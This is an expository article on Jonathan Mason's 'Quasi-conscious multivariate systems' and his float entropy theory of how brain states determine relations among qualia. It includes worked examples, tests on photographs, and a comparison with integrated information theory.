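# Jonathan Mason's "Quasi-conscious multivariate systems"

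## The question the paper asks and the 2012 theory behind it

*Quasi‐conscious multivariate systems* (2016) is a paper by Jonathan W. D. Mason, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, about the structure of conscious experience. In our experience, red looks more like orange than like green, some smells resemble each other, and two points in the field of view may be close together or far apart. Mason asks how a brain could determine such relations by itself. He proposes that learning makes a brain far more likely to be in some states than in others, and that this bias singles out certain relations as the best fit. He measures the fit with a quantity called expected float entropy.

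Mason's aim is narrower than a full theory of consciousness. Oxford Mathematics, announcing the paper in February 2016, acknowledged how hard it is to account for the particular look of a colour. The relations between colours are much easier to recognise, and Mason starts with them. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, a 2020 article that covers several theories of this type, describes his as a proposal for how brain states "determine relations among qualia", the felt qualities of experience.

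### Reading a brain without a key

A neuroscientist can interpret a brain state because she knows what caused others like it. She shows a volunteer pictures, records the activity that follows each one, and eventually learns to infer the picture from the activity. Mason (2013), in *Consciousness and the structuring property of typical data*, the first statement of the theory, noted that methods for reconstructing images from brain scans often depend on this knowledge during set-up. The brain itself has no list of which outside event produced which pattern of firing. Imagining a small observer in the head who consults such a list wouldn't help, because we would then have to explain how that observer's own states came to mean anything.

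Mason's motivating example is vision. Signals from the eye pass to the primary visual cortex, or V1, a folded sheet at the back of the brain that carries a map of the retina. Mason gives two reasons why the geometry of what we see cannot come from the geometry of this sheet. The map is roughly logarithmic, so equal steps outward from the centre of the retina cover less and less cortex. It is also in two pieces, because the right half of each retina projects to the right side of the brain and the left half to the left side. The image in a single eye is therefore distorted and split between two separate patches of tissue, yet we see one seamless scene.

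The anatomy is well established. *Human retinotopic mapping* (Ribeiro, Benson and Puckett, 2025) traces the evidence from soldiers' bullet wounds in the Russo-Japanese War to modern brain imaging. This evidence shows that each half of the visual field is represented on the opposite side of the brain, with extra cortex for the centre of vision. Himmelberg, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking the V1 map*, scanned 40 people and fitted a curve to the amount of cortex per degree of visual angle. The curve gives about 5.6 millimetres per degree at 2 degrees from the centre of gaze and about 1.8 at 9 degrees. They also found more cortex for the horizontal line through the centre of gaze than for the vertical one. If the cortical sheet determined the geometry of what we see, the world should appear to bulge in the middle and stretch sideways.

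However, as Ribeiro and colleagues stress, the map does keep neighbouring points together within each hemisphere. It distorts the distances between points and breaks the join down the middle. Even a perfect map would not answer Mason's question, because someone would still have to look at the cortex to read the distances off it.

### Typical data and the compact-disc library

Mason uses statistics instead of layout. He starts from a system of nodes, where a node may be a neuron, a group of neurons or a pixel sampled from a photograph. Each node can be in any of a finite set of states, called its node repertoire. The states of all the nodes make up one system state (a "data element" in the 2016 paper). Twenty-five nodes with ten states each allow 10^25 system states, nearly all of which will never occur. The system's typical data is a finite sample of the states that do occur.

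On this view, a brain state is almost meaningless alone and gets its meaning from the relations that the brain's typical states define. A moment of consciousness is the brain state together with those relations. Mason needed the typical states to belong to the brain itself, because otherwise the theory would again depend on an outside record of causes. He appealed to Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that fire together. If neighbouring points on the retina usually receive the same stimulation, V1 will learn to produce the same pairings on its own. He cited experimental support for one version of this learning rule in V1, but granted that the full complexity of the visual system needed further investigation.

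He illustrated the idea with what he called the Definitive Player Problem. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder heard him present it at an Oxford workshop and retold it in *The Mathematics of Consciousness* (2021), a transcript on her blog Backreaction. Someone has a stack of compact discs and a player with no information about the order in which to read the bits. The problem can't be solved with a single disc, because some reading order will turn it into your favourite song, provided the song has the right number of ones and zeros. The same order will most likely produce noise from the next disc. It is much harder to find an order that produces something orderly from every disc, and with a large enough library it can be possible to identify the player that suits it. Each disc stands for a brain state, the library for the typical data, and the player for the set of relations.

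This works for discs because music is orderly. Mason assumes that experience is orderly in the same way, and he eventually stated this as a "fundamental postulate" in his 2021 paper, *Model Unity and the Unity of Consciousness*. Hossenfelder judged all the approaches she had heard about at the workshop, including Mason's, "way too simple to be correct" and at best first steps.

### Four nodes in a line

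A toy example in the earlier paper shows how typical data can yield a shape. The system has four nodes, a, b, c and d, each with two possible states, which gives sixteen system states, S1 to S16. The typical data consist of S5, S10 and S13. For each pair of nodes, Mason calculates the share of typical states in which the two agree. The pairs a and c, c and d, and d and b each agree in two of the three states. The pairs a and d, and c and b, each agree in one, and a and b never agree.

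He then keeps the pairs that agree more than half the time. This cutoff gives the yes-or-no relation that differs least, on average, from the patterns of agreement in the individual typical states. The three remaining links, a–c, c–d and d–b, join the nodes in a line, in the order acdb. Nothing in the set-up placed the nodes on a line, but in this order every typical state has exactly one change of value along the row.

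The paper introduces float entropy here. It measures, in bits, how many of the possible system states fit a given relation at least as well as the current state does. S10, where the change comes in the middle of the line, scores 1 bit. S5 and S13, where one end node differs from the other three, each score 2.58 bits. The worst-fitting state, S9, in which a matches d and c matches b, scores 4 bits, the maximum for sixteen states.

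Mason repeated the exercise with S6, S9 and S16 as the typical data, and the four nodes formed a closed ring instead of a line. Each relation suits its own sample and fits the other badly:

| Relation | Average float entropy of S5, S10, S13 | Average float entropy of S6, S9, S16 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 2.06 bits | 3.55 bits |
| Ring | 3.87 bits | 2.58 bits |

Mason already had the idea of choosing relations that keep average float entropy low in 2012, and the 2016 paper generalised it. He dates the theory to 2012 in both *From Learning to Consciousness* (2019) and the abstract of a conference talk, *Expected Float Entropy Minimisation* (2019).

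The example also shows that the method cannot determine which end of the line comes first. The lines acdb and bdca have the same links, so the typical data determine only which items are neighbours. This is consistent with the talk's abstract, where Mason claims to explain the content of consciousness only "up to relationship isomorphism". Two arrangements count as the same if their items can be matched one to one in a way that preserves the strength of every relation.

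### The 105 photographs

For a larger test, Mason used 105 digital photographs of everyday scenes, all taken with the same seven-megapixel camera. A computer program centred a five-by-five grid of sampling points on each photograph and recorded each point's brightness class. The 25 points served as nodes, and each photograph provided one system state. Mason tested whether the grid could be recovered from agreement between points, without information about their positions.

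Mason had a reason to expect that it would. Abrupt transitions between light and dark are fairly sparse in most scenes. Suppose that n of them cross a line of length l through the field of view, at random places. The probability that at least one falls between two points a distance d apart is then

1 − (1 − d/l)^n.

With five transitions, two points a fiftieth of the line apart have a transition between them about 10 per cent of the time, and two points half the line apart have one 97 per cent of the time. Nearby points should therefore usually share a brightness class, and should do so much more often than distant points.

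The relation was close to that of the true grid, and it got closer as Mason increased the number of photographs from 1 to 105. This happened only when his settings for the spacing of the grid points and the number of brightness classes together fell on a particular curve. The number of classes matters because even distant points agree by chance when there are very few classes, and even neighbours differ when there are very many.

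That dependence limits what the study can support, because Mason judged success by comparison with a grid he already knew. The photographs evidently contain enough information to recover the grid once someone has chosen the settings well, but a brain has no correct grid to check against. Mason suggested that the system itself should determine how finely to divide a node's states, so that two firing rates count as one state if the difference between them affects nothing else. He did not build this into the test.

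Camera pixels are not neurons, and Mason spoke only of a "good analogy". He proposed a more direct experiment with functional MRI. The nodes would be voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner can distinguish, and the distance between two voxels would be one minus their strength of relation. If the theory is on the right track, rearranging the voxels to fit these distances should make the viewed image recognisable, which it is not in the raw scan. He suggested starting with the simplest possible stimulus, a single edge in a random place.

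### From points to objects

Mason wanted the theory to cover more than geometry. He defined an object, roughly, as a pattern that recurs within typical states. To measure how one object relates to another, he took the states that contain the first and calculated the share that also contain the second. This relation can be asymmetric, because a rare pattern may nearly always appear with a common one, while the common one mostly appears without it.

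After describing relations between objects, Mason turned to the binding problem, the question of how activity in separate regions of the brain can amount to a single experience. His example is the sight of a coffee cup, the sound of a radio and the taste of the coffee, all experienced at once. If the theory is correct, he wrote, the answer is "quite straightforward", because one brain state, in the context of relations that run across the whole brain, already contains all three. But this assumes that the whole brain counts as one system, which is a large part of what needs explaining. The photograph study does not support that assumption, because it concerned only points within a single picture.

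### What the second paper took up

The earlier paper ends with six open questions. Mason asked whether the theory could explain the experience of red or would need extending, and what other relations typical data define. He also asked how the theory connects with integrated information theory, Giulio Tononi's account of consciousness in terms of causal integration. The remaining questions were whether neurons are the right nodes, which relations between objects contribute to consciousness in a given state, and whether a node should stand for a neuron over a short stretch of time.

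In the 2016 paper, Mason compares his theory with Tononi's and studies the effects of combining and splitting nodes. He only sketches a treatment of time, replacing each node with a short run of successive states, and expects the resulting geometry to gain a dimension. He discusses relations between colours but does not explain why any one colour, such as red, looks the way it does.

The mathematics changed more than the question did. In the photograph study, two brightness classes either matched or did not, so neighbouring shades of grey counted as no more alike than black and white. The later version replaces these yes-or-no links with strengths from 0 to 1 and adds a second table for the node states. The typical data must then determine both which shades are similar and which points are close.

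Mason wrote the first paper after his PhD, using facilities at the University of Nottingham. He posted it on the preprint server arXiv in 2012, and the journal *Complexity* published it in January 2013. He posted the second on arXiv in January 2015. *Complexity* published it that November and later placed it in the September 2016 issue, so both years appear in citations. By then Mason was at Oxford.

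The "quasi" in the title has no technical meaning. The paper's table of notation has no entry for "quasi-conscious", and Mason gives no test for identifying quasi-conscious systems. He does propose a minimum condition that a mechanism must meet to contribute to consciousness, but he does not use it to define the term. The systems he analyses are mostly small sets of sampled pixels, which nobody takes to be conscious. "Quasi" seems to refer to the one property they would share with a conscious brain if he is right, which is that their typical states define relations. He ends by hoping that future research will determine how far "quasi" can be removed from the title.

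## Float entropy and the relations that minimise it

Typical data can single out relations only if we can score how well a candidate set of relations fits the data. Mason's earlier paper introduced his score, float entropy, using a sender and a receiver. In ordinary information theory, both have the list of possible messages, and the sender transmits just enough to pick one out. Mason's receiver instead has only the nodes and a relation between them, and she expects a message that suits the relation. Float entropy is meant to measure how much more information she needs to identify the actual state.

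### From two tables to a score

The 2016 version starts from a table that gives every pair of items in a set a strength from 0 to 1, which Mason calls a weighted relation. Unless he states otherwise, each item has strength 1 with itself, and the strength between a and b is the same as between b and a. He uses two of these tables, R for the nodes, such as points in a photograph, and U for the node repertoire, such as shades of grey. Neither table is fixed in advance, and the aim is to find the pair of tables that best suits the system.

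A system state connects the two tables. Suppose node a is in state f(a) and node b is in state f(b). Looking up these two states in U gives a strength, U(f(a), f(b)), for that pair of nodes. Repeating this for every pair produces a new table on the nodes, which depends on the system state. Mason measures how far this induced table is from R by adding up the absolute differences between their entries:

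d = Σ |R(a, b) − U(f(a), f(b))|, summed over all ordered pairs of nodes.

An example with invented numbers shows what U contributes. Three points lie in a row, and there are three shades. R is 0.9 for each pair of neighbouring points and 0.3 for the two ends. U is 0.5 between black and grey, 0.5 between grey and white, and 0.1 between black and white. The sequence black, grey, white then lies at a distance of 2.0 from R, and black, white, grey lies at 2.8, so the smooth gradient fits better. With yes-or-no matching, the two sequences would score the same because all three points have different shades in both.

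The next step is to count. For a system state s, Mason counts all the possible states whose distance from R is no greater than that of s, including s itself. The float entropy of s is the base-2 logarithm of this number:

fe(R, U, s) = log₂ #{t : d(t) ≤ d(s)}.

Float entropy ranges from 0, when s fits better than every other state, to the logarithm of the total number of states. A system of five nodes with four states each has 1,024 states, so its maximum is 10 bits. Mason compares the definition with Boltzmann's entropy in physics, which depends on how many microscopic arrangements satisfy some large-scale condition. For float entropy, the condition is that a state fits the relations at least as well as s does.

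Expected float entropy is the average over all system states, weighted by their probabilities:

efe(R, U, P) = Σ P(s) fe(R, U, s).

P is usually unknown, so Mason averages the float entropies of the typical data instead. His central proposal is that a system defines the R and U that minimise efe. These are relations that the probable states fit well and few other states fit equally well.

This doesn't require the brain to calculate anything. In *Model Unity and the Unity of Consciousness*, Mason explained that the minimum is an emergent property of the system, due to its bias. He added that the learning that produces the bias might be a rough, distributed counterpart of the minimisation, but the definition doesn't depend on that.

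The 2012 theory is a special case. If U is 1 for identical node states and 0 for different ones, and R can only be 0 or 1, the distance counts the entries on which two yes-or-no relations disagree, and Mason points out that the old definition of float entropy follows. The procedure did change, though, from using a cutoff of one half, which was a good way to keep the average float entropy low, to using the low average itself as the criterion in 2016.

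### A system with two nodes

The following example applies Mason's definition exactly and is small enough to work by hand, though it is not his. Two nodes can each be in state 0 or 1. The system states 00 and 11 each have probability 0.45, and 01 and 10 each have probability 0.05, so the nodes agree nine times out of ten. Let U(0,1) = 0, which treats the two node states as completely unlike. The only entry of R left to choose is the strength between the two nodes, which we also call R.

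Suppose R = 1. The induced table is at distance 0 from R in states 00 and 11, and at distance 2 in states 01 and 10. Two states fit R at least as well as 00 does, so the float entropy of 00 is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and the same goes for 11. All four states fit at least as well as 01, so 01 and 10 have 2 bits each. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 bits. Setting R = 0 swaps the values, so the more common states, 00 and 11, have 2 bits each.

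| Relations | fe of 00 and 11 | fe of 01 and 10 | efe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1, U(0,1) = 0 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1.1 bits |
| R = 0, U(0,1) = 0 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1.9 bits |
| Both tables 1 everywhere | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

In the last row, everything is fully related to everything else, so every state fits perfectly. All four states therefore tie, and because the count includes ties, each gets the maximum, which is the worst score. Mason noted in 2019 that the "less than or equal to" sign in the definition is there to rule out such trivial solutions. Because ties count, tables of 1s also reach the maximum efe for every system, whatever its bias. They therefore give no information about any particular system, which is why Mason doesn't look for the relations that maximise efe.

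Any R above 0.5 gives the same minimum of 1.1 bits, because 00 and 11 remain closer to R than 01 and 10 do. U can vary too. If U(0,1) is 0.4, for instance, any R above 0.7 gives the minimum. The data show that the nodes are strongly related compared with the two node states, but they don't distinguish an R of 0.8 from one of 0.9. This is what Mason means when he writes that a system defines its relations "up to a certain resolution". A finite system has only finitely many possible efe values, while the table entries can vary continuously, so some efe values must come from infinitely many tables.

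*Mathematical Models of Consciousness* states that the 2016 paper does not discuss whether minimisers exist or are unique. A minimiser always exists, because a finite set of efe values has a smallest member. Mason does address uniqueness when he compares his theory with integrated information theory, saying that all but trivial systems have many solutions. He doesn't say how widely these solutions can differ before they stop giving one coherent set of relations.

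Symmetry is a separate source of ambiguity. The same article shows that if relabelling the nodes and their states leaves every probability unchanged, relabelling the best tables in the same way gives equally good tables. Exchanging 0 and 1 in the two-node system changes no probability, so the minimisation cannot determine which state is 0. This matters more for a theory of experience than the loss of decimal places, because the relations can leave two qualities interchangeable however precisely the data determine the strengths between them.

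If all four system states are instead equally likely, R = 1 and R = 0 both give 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Treating the nodes as fully related therefore ties with treating them as not related at all, so this system does not single out a relationship between its nodes.

### The resemblance to Shannon entropy

Shannon entropy, written H, is the standard measure of the information in a random source. It is the average of log₂(1/P(s)), and for the biased two-node system it comes to 1.47 bits. Oxford Mathematics announced float entropy as a version of Shannon entropy that has relationships as parameters. In the paper, Mason warned against confusing the two, but he argued that they are similar by way of an intermediate quantity. Write A(s) for the set of states that fit the relations at least as well as s. Float entropy is the logarithm of the size of A(s). The intermediate quantity uses probabilities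 instead:

Σ P(s) log₂ (1 / P(s | A(s))).

This has the form of a Shannon entropy in which each state's probability is conditional on A(s). Since s always belongs to A(s), the fraction equals P(A(s))/P(s). If the states in A(s) all have about the same probability, this ratio is roughly the number of states in the set, and the sum comes out close to efe. Mason also rewrote it as

H + Σ P(s) log₂ P(A(s)),

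where the added term lies between −H and 0. With tables of 1s everywhere, A(s) contains every state, the added term vanishes, and H is left.

In the two-node system, the sum is about 1.33 bits for R = 1 and 1.47 for tables of 1s, compared with efe values of 1.1 and 2, so both measures are lower for R = 1. But the sum is lower still for R = 0, at 1.14 bits. Minimising it would therefore lead to the conclusion that two nodes which agree 90 per cent of the time are unrelated.

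The added term explains the reversal. A relation lowers the sum when it places states in sets with low total probability. With R = 0, the rare states 01 and 10 form a set with probability 0.1, which takes 0.33 bits off H. With R = 1, the common states form a set with probability 0.9, which takes off only 0.14 bits. Efe counts the states in each set and ignores their probabilities, so grouping rare states has no such advantage.

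Mason repeated the argument for similarity in 2019 but later found the problem in his own calculations, while looking for a replacement for efe, which is slow to compute. He reported in *Model Unity and the Unity of Consciousness* that the sum does not behave like efe unless the probabilities are close to uniform, which they usually aren't. The two measures are identical when the probabilities are exactly uniform, but in that case the two-node system does not favour either of two opposite relations anyway.

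Mason's 2019 paper also makes a different connection to Shannon's theory. Mason divides the system states into groups and uses the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about the state once we know its group. To form a group, he takes the most probable ungrouped state and adds every other ungrouped state that fits the relations at least as well. He repeats this until no states are left. If two candidates are equally probable, he starts with the one that has fewer states in its set A(s).

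In the two-node system, this restores the correct preference for R = 1 over R = 0. With R = 1, the groups are {00, 11} and {01, 10}, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains in each. With R = 0, the first group contains all four states, so the full 1.47 bits remain.

| Relations | efe | Shannon-like sum | Conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1, U(0,1) = 0 | 1.1 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| R = 0, U(0,1) = 0 | 1.9 | 1.14 | 1.47 |
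| Both tables 1 everywhere | 2 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

One success on four states proves little, and Mason had no results for the method when he published it. In 2021 he wrote that several other substitutes, which he did not name, had also failed to reproduce efe. He kept the original definition.

The example also casts doubt on Mason's description of efe as the information needed to specify the state beyond what the relations already provide. The lowest efe is 1.1 bits, but no code can identify a long run of this system's states with fewer than 1.47 bits per state on average. The relations can't make up the difference, because they are the same whatever state the system is in. One bit is enough to tell 00 from 11 only for someone who already knows that the two nodes agree. It is safer to treat efe as a measure of fit, even though its unit is bits.

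### Searching for the minimum

Five nodes with four states each have ten pairs of nodes and six pairs of node states, so there are sixteen strengths to determine. Mason uses what he calls a binary search, which starts with every strength at one half. The program tries every combination of moving each strength up or down by a quarter, and keeps the combination with the lowest efe. It repeats this with steps of an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on, until two or more combinations tie for the lowest efe.

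The two-node system has only two strengths, R and U(0,1), and each cycle tests four combinations of them. In the first cycle, R = 0.75 and U(0,1) = 0.25 clearly give the lowest efe, 1.1 bits. In the second, three of the four combinations give 1.1, so the search stops and returns the tables from the first cycle. In these tables the nodes are closely related and the node states are not, which is about as much as these probabilities can determine.

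The cost grows quickly. For n nodes with m states, each cycle requires

2^((n(n−1) + m(m−1))/2)

calculations of efe. Five nodes with four states need 65,536 per cycle, and a fifth state raises this to more than a million. Nine nodes with four states would need about 4.4 trillion. Each calculation also takes longer as the system grows, because it has to compare all the possible system states, and every extra four-state node makes these four times as numerous. For his larger systems Mason therefore guessed the tables and checked whether their efe was low compared with that of randomly chosen ones.

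The search can also miss the minimum. After the first cycle a strength is at either 0.25 or 0.75, and the remaining steps are too small in total to move it back across one half, so a wrong first step can't be undone. Mason reran the search on data from one of his photograph tests, measuring distance by the largest single difference between two tables instead of the sum of all the differences. It returned tables with an efe of 5.306 bits. The tables he had already found with the original distance had an efe of 5.274 bits under the new one, so the second search had missed the minimum.

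Mason ran that comparison to find out how much the theory depends on the choice of distance. He took it as some evidence that the choice matters little, since tables found with one distance did well under the other, but he accepted that "pathological" distances would give very different solutions. He also proved that one can relabel all the strengths between 0 and 1 without affecting the theory, if the distance and the reading of the numbers change to match. A strength of 0.8 therefore has no meaning apart from the distance that produced it. Mason hoped that further work would identify the best class of distances.

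Because the 2021 paper depends on comparing minimum values, Mason searched for them more carefully. His grid method, developed from the binary search, needed over 30 million calculations of efe for some of the results. Where necessary, he checked it with the Nelder–Mead method, a standard 1965 procedure that keeps a small set of trial solutions and repeatedly replaces the worst one. Nelder–Mead is much faster but less reliable, so agreement between the two methods is better evidence than either result alone.

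### Relations among groups of nodes

R and U describe only single nodes and their states, which may not be the right level for a brain. U compares colours when the nodes are pixels, but it compares states of neurons when the nodes are neurons in the visual cortex. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* objects that it is then unclear why U should account for blue looking like turquoise. The joint states of a group of neurons could be rich enough to correspond to colours, but if groups serve as nodes, the theory needs a way to choose them.

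The choice matters even in tiny systems. Mason considers six nodes with two states each, which can also be grouped into three pairs with four states each. The system has 64 states either way. If all six nodes become a single node, R has only one entry, the strength of that node's relation to itself. Every state then fits equally well and scores the maximum of 6 bits, and any relations among the original six are lost.

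Multi-relational float entropy uses several levels of grouping at once. Besides R and U, it has tables R₁ and U₁, R₂ and U₂, and so on, for nodes made by combining the original ones. A state t counts toward the float entropy of s only if it fits every pair of tables at least as well as s does, and the float entropy is again the logarithm of the number of such states.

Mason aims to find relations between things more complex than points and shades. If R has given the points of a picture their geometry, the joint state of a group of points is a small image, and U₁ can record how similar such images are. He suggests a link with Gestalt psychology, which studies how people perceive patterns as wholes. At a higher level, the whole visual cortex might be one node and the whole auditory cortex another, and the tables could then relate sights to sounds. He concedes that this step needs care, because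 under the definitions all nodes share one repertoire, and these two would not.

Adding a condition can remove states from the count but never add any, so efe always falls or stays the same. A lower value is therefore no evidence that the new relations belong to the system. Mason instead proposes including the conditions that make the best relations stand out further from randomly chosen ones.

In 2019 Mason widened the definition so that a new node can be anything whose state depends on the states of the original nodes, including an object or a place. In the case he described in detail, nine points form a three-by-three grid, and eight groups of three points serve as the new nodes. Each group has 64 possible joint states, which he reduced to three classes: those where all three shades are the same, those where the shades differ but are closely related according to U, and all others. He expected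 R₁ to show strong relations between parallel groups, but he did not run the calculation.

Mason also selected the groups and classes himself, whereas a brain would have to select them on its own. He suggests that the brain may already contain the necessary nodes. Some neurons are active only when activity related to a particular object is present, and the theory could treat them as ordinary nodes from the start. In *Model Unity and the Unity of Consciousness* (2021), he acknowledged that little work had been done on the multi-relational version.

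## Tests on photographs and the condition for contributing to consciousness

### Five pixels and four greys

Mason had no recordings of brain states, so he used photographs again. For his main test he took 200 pictures of everyday scenes, removed the colour, raised the contrast and reduced the brightness levels to four shades of grey. From each picture he sampled the same five points, ten pixels apart, with three in a row and two beneath the first two. Each picture supplied one state of a five-node system with 1,024 possible states. He then searched for the tables R and U with the lowest expected float entropy (efe).

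After ten cycles the search found tables with an efe of 4.916 bits, out of a maximum of 10. To see how unusual this was, Mason filled R and U with random strengths 200,000 times and plotted the results as an efe-histogram. The average efe was about 9.18 bits, 4.26 above the result of the search. Converted from bits, these values mean that about 30 of the 1,024 possible states typically fit at least as well as the photograph in question with the best tables, compared with about 580 with random tables.

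The strengths in R largely follow the layout of the five points:

| Position of the two points | Strengths in R |
|---|---|
| Next to each other | 1.00, 0.98, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92 |
| Diagonal | 0.88, 0.78, 0.75 |
| Two steps along the row | 0.62 |
| Two steps along and one down | 0.73 |

The five neighbouring pairs are the strongest, so someone who had never seen the layout could draw it from the table. The table is less accurate for longer distances. The two points furthest apart have a strength of 0.73, higher than the 0.62 for a slightly closer pair.

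The greys also came out in order. Neighbouring greys have strengths between 0.31 and 0.41 in U, greys two steps apart have 0.05 or 0.10, and black and white have 0.004. So a single criterion produced the order of the greys and the arrangement of the points, and Mason concluded that a system determines both together.

As in 2012, Mason chose the grid spacing and the number of greys himself. He tried only one combination, so we can't tell whether the new method is less sensitive to these settings than the old one.

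### The same search on random data

A search that can adjust sixteen strengths will find tables that do better than average even in data with no structure. Mason measured this effect by drawing 200 states at random from the 1,024 and searching again. The best tables were only 0.62 bits below the average of the histogram, which had no left tail. A second random sample led to very different tables, probably because the search fitted accidental patterns in each sample.

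He then made a data set that contained each of the 1,024 states exactly once, so all were equally likely. This time the search stopped during its first cycle, because many combinations of strengths tied for the lowest efe. Mason traced the ties partly to symmetry. Swapping the columns for any two nodes, such as 3 and 4, leaves the same 1,024 states, so any table R does equally well with those two nodes exchanged.

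There is also an arithmetical reason why such a system can't single out its relations. If no two states fit equally well, the best-fitting state has a float entropy of log₂ 1, the next has log₂ 2, and so on up to log₂ 1,024. If all the states are also equally likely, these values average about 8.56 bits, whatever order the states come in. Changing the tables reorders the states but doesn't change the average, except that ties raise it, so the histogram for this data set has its longer tail on the right.

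### Nine points, nine colours and a second distance

The remaining photograph tests are weaker because Mason guessed the relations. For a three-by-three grid, he used 400 photographs and four greys. The 262,144 possible states were too many for the search, so he extended the tables from the five-point test to nine points. Their efe was well below that of 2,000 random pairs of tables, and the gap was larger than for five points. The comparison shows that tables based on the real grid fit the photographs unusually well, but not that they fit best.

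The colour test used 600 photographs. Mason removed the blue and kept three levels each of red and green, which gives nine colours and, with five points, 59,049 possible states. The search would have needed about 70 trillion calculations of efe per cycle, so he guessed R from the layout and tried two guesses for U. The obvious guess, which treats colours as alike if their red and green levels are close, gave an efe of 7.98 bits. The other gave 7.29 bits.

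In the better table, two colours are strongly related if one has more red and more green than the other, by the same amount. They are weakly related if one has more red and the other has more green. Pure red and pure green are therefore almost unrelated, with a strength of 0.015. A plausible reason is that shadows change both levels together, so the same surface often appears in lighter and darker versions of one colour. The less obvious guess did better, which is encouraging because it suggests that photographs contain information about how colours are related. But Mason compared only two tables, and accepted that the true minimum could be "somewhat different".

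When Mason reran the five-point search with the largest single difference as the distance, it missed the better tables from the main test. The new U still had the greys in order, but the new R no longer showed the layout. The third point in the row had the same strength, 0.84, with each of the other four, although only one of them was next to it. Recovering the grid therefore depended on both the photographs and a search that could find the better tables.

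### Regrouping the nodes

In all these tests, each node was a single pixel. Mason wanted to know whether the data alone support that choice, since no one specifies which parts of a brain are its nodes. He set up seven systems, each with 400 photographs, three to six nodes, and two to nine greys. In some systems he combined the nodes in pairs, and in the others he split every node in two, so that, for example, a pixel with nine greys became two nodes with three states each. He chose the pairings and splits at random.

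In every case, the histogram for the original pixels was more skewed to the left and had a bigger gap between its average and its minimum. In most cases, the lowest efe Mason observed was also lower for the original pixels. The effect appeared both when he combined nodes and when he split them, so the number of nodes alone can't explain it. He concluded that the groupings with the longest left tails are the important ones. In *Model Unity and the Unity of Consciousness*, he suggested that a system might determine its own nodes by the length of the tail, the lowest efe, or a combination of the two.

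The evidence is modest. The seven systems used only five sets of data, since two reused data from two others. Mason warned that the observed minimum could vary a lot between runs, because so few random tables fall in the tail. A random regrouping is also a weak comparison. It may join pixels from opposite corners or give neighbouring greys unrelated codes. A stricter test would compare single pixels with sensible alternatives, such as pairs of adjacent pixels.

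Mason also proved that if all of a system's states are equally likely, they stay equally likely when its nodes are combined or split. Regrouping the nodes therefore can't give a completely unbiased system a left tail.

### The condition

From these results, Mason proposed a condition for a mechanism, meaning a small part of a larger system, to contribute to consciousness. The mechanism will "at least need an inherent probability distribution" on its set of states, where "inherent" means that the bias belongs to the mechanism itself. That distribution must give an efe-histogram with a long left tail, because such a tail means that a few relations fit far better than nearly all others, so the mechanism strongly determines them.

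The words "at least" make this a necessary condition, so Mason doesn't claim that everything with a long left tail contributes to consciousness. He offers no sufficient condition. In 2021 he was still unsure how to construct a single measure of consciousness, and thought that several were probably needed.

Mason also gives no threshold for what counts as a long tail. A fixed number of bits would be a poor threshold, because the gap grew when he went from five points to nine. The shape of the histogram also depends on how one draws the random tables. He drew each strength evenly between 0 and 1, and pointed out that the meaning of "evenly" has to match the measure of distance.

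A strongly biased system doesn't necessarily have a tail, because its best relations may be easy to find by chance. In the earlier system of two nodes that agree nine times out of ten, a quarter of random choices of R and U reach the minimum efe of 1.1 bits, and the rest give 1.9.

In 2019 Mason used the condition to predict which brain regions contribute to consciousness. Efficient compression removes regularities, so a region that handles highly compressed information should have a more uniform distribution than other regions. He therefore expected the regions that contribute to consciousness to lie before and after the stages of high compression. Finding that experience depends on a region with no left tail would count against the theory.

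### Adding relations to the axioms of IIT

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts instead from axioms, which are properties that Tononi and his colleagues hold to be true of every experience. They then infer what a physical system must be like to have those properties. The version Mason discussed had five axioms: consciousness exists, it is composed of many aspects, each experience differs from countless others, each is a whole, and each has definite limits.

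Mason wanted to add a sixth axiom, which says that consciousness is full of relationships, which provide its relational content. He argued that the list of axioms has to be complete because the rest of IIT is built on it. He also found it hard to think of any experience without relations.

Mason acknowledged that IIT had begun to address relations. Balduzzi and Tononi (2009), in *Qualia*, represented an experience as a shape in a space of probability distributions, and proposed that similar shapes correspond to similar experiences. They also described how the information from two connections can be "entangled", so that the two together contribute something they do not contribute separately. In a grid, nearby connections would be entangled, which gives a notion of a local region and so a beginning of geometry. Mason welcomed this, but thought the theory had not made relations a priority. Oxford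 Mathematics went further in 2016 and called IIT "ill-suited" to determining relational content.

That judgement is now out of date. In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, Haun and Tononi (2019) argued that space feels extended because experience contains countless "spots" related by connection, fusion and inclusion. The current version of the theory, set out in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), has an axiom of composition that describes experience as made of distinctions and the relations that bind them.

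Mason's sixth axiom has thus become part of one of IIT's original five, at least in name, though the two theories define relations differently. In IIT 4.0, relations are overlaps between the causes and effects that different parts of a system specify. Mason's relations are strengths of similarity, and they depend on how often the system is in each of its states. He later wrote in *Model Unity and the Unity of Consciousness* that IIT's axioms also overlook the smoothness of experience, meaning that it has no unnecessary breaks.

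### A chip with a million photodiodes

Mason compared the two theories using an example from the IIT literature, which appears in *An information integration theory of consciousness* and again in Balduzzi and Tononi. In the example, a camera's sensor chip has a million photodiodes, each either on or off. The chip has 2^1,000,000 possible states, so by one standard it carries a million bits of information, yet hardly anyone thinks it sees the picture.

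IIT's explanation is that the photodiodes don't affect each other. If we cut the chip into a million pieces, each piece would respond to light as before. Balduzzi and Tononi make this precise by asking what the current state of a system implies about its previous state. They answer this once for the whole system and once for its parts taken separately, treating any influence between parts as noise. Integrated information is the difference between the two answers, for the division into parts that loses the least information. For the chip the answers are identical, so its integrated information is zero. By contrast, cutting the 200 million fibres between the two halves of the cerebral cortex leaves each half seeing only one side of the visual field.

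Mason offered an alternative, or possibly complementary, explanation, which is that interactions between neurons matter because they give the brain its bias. A photodiode has no bias, because the incoming light determines its state. Mason doubted that the chip defines a probability distribution at all. If it does, he argued, all its states are equally likely, and we know from the random data that such a system has no left tail and no coherent set of relations.

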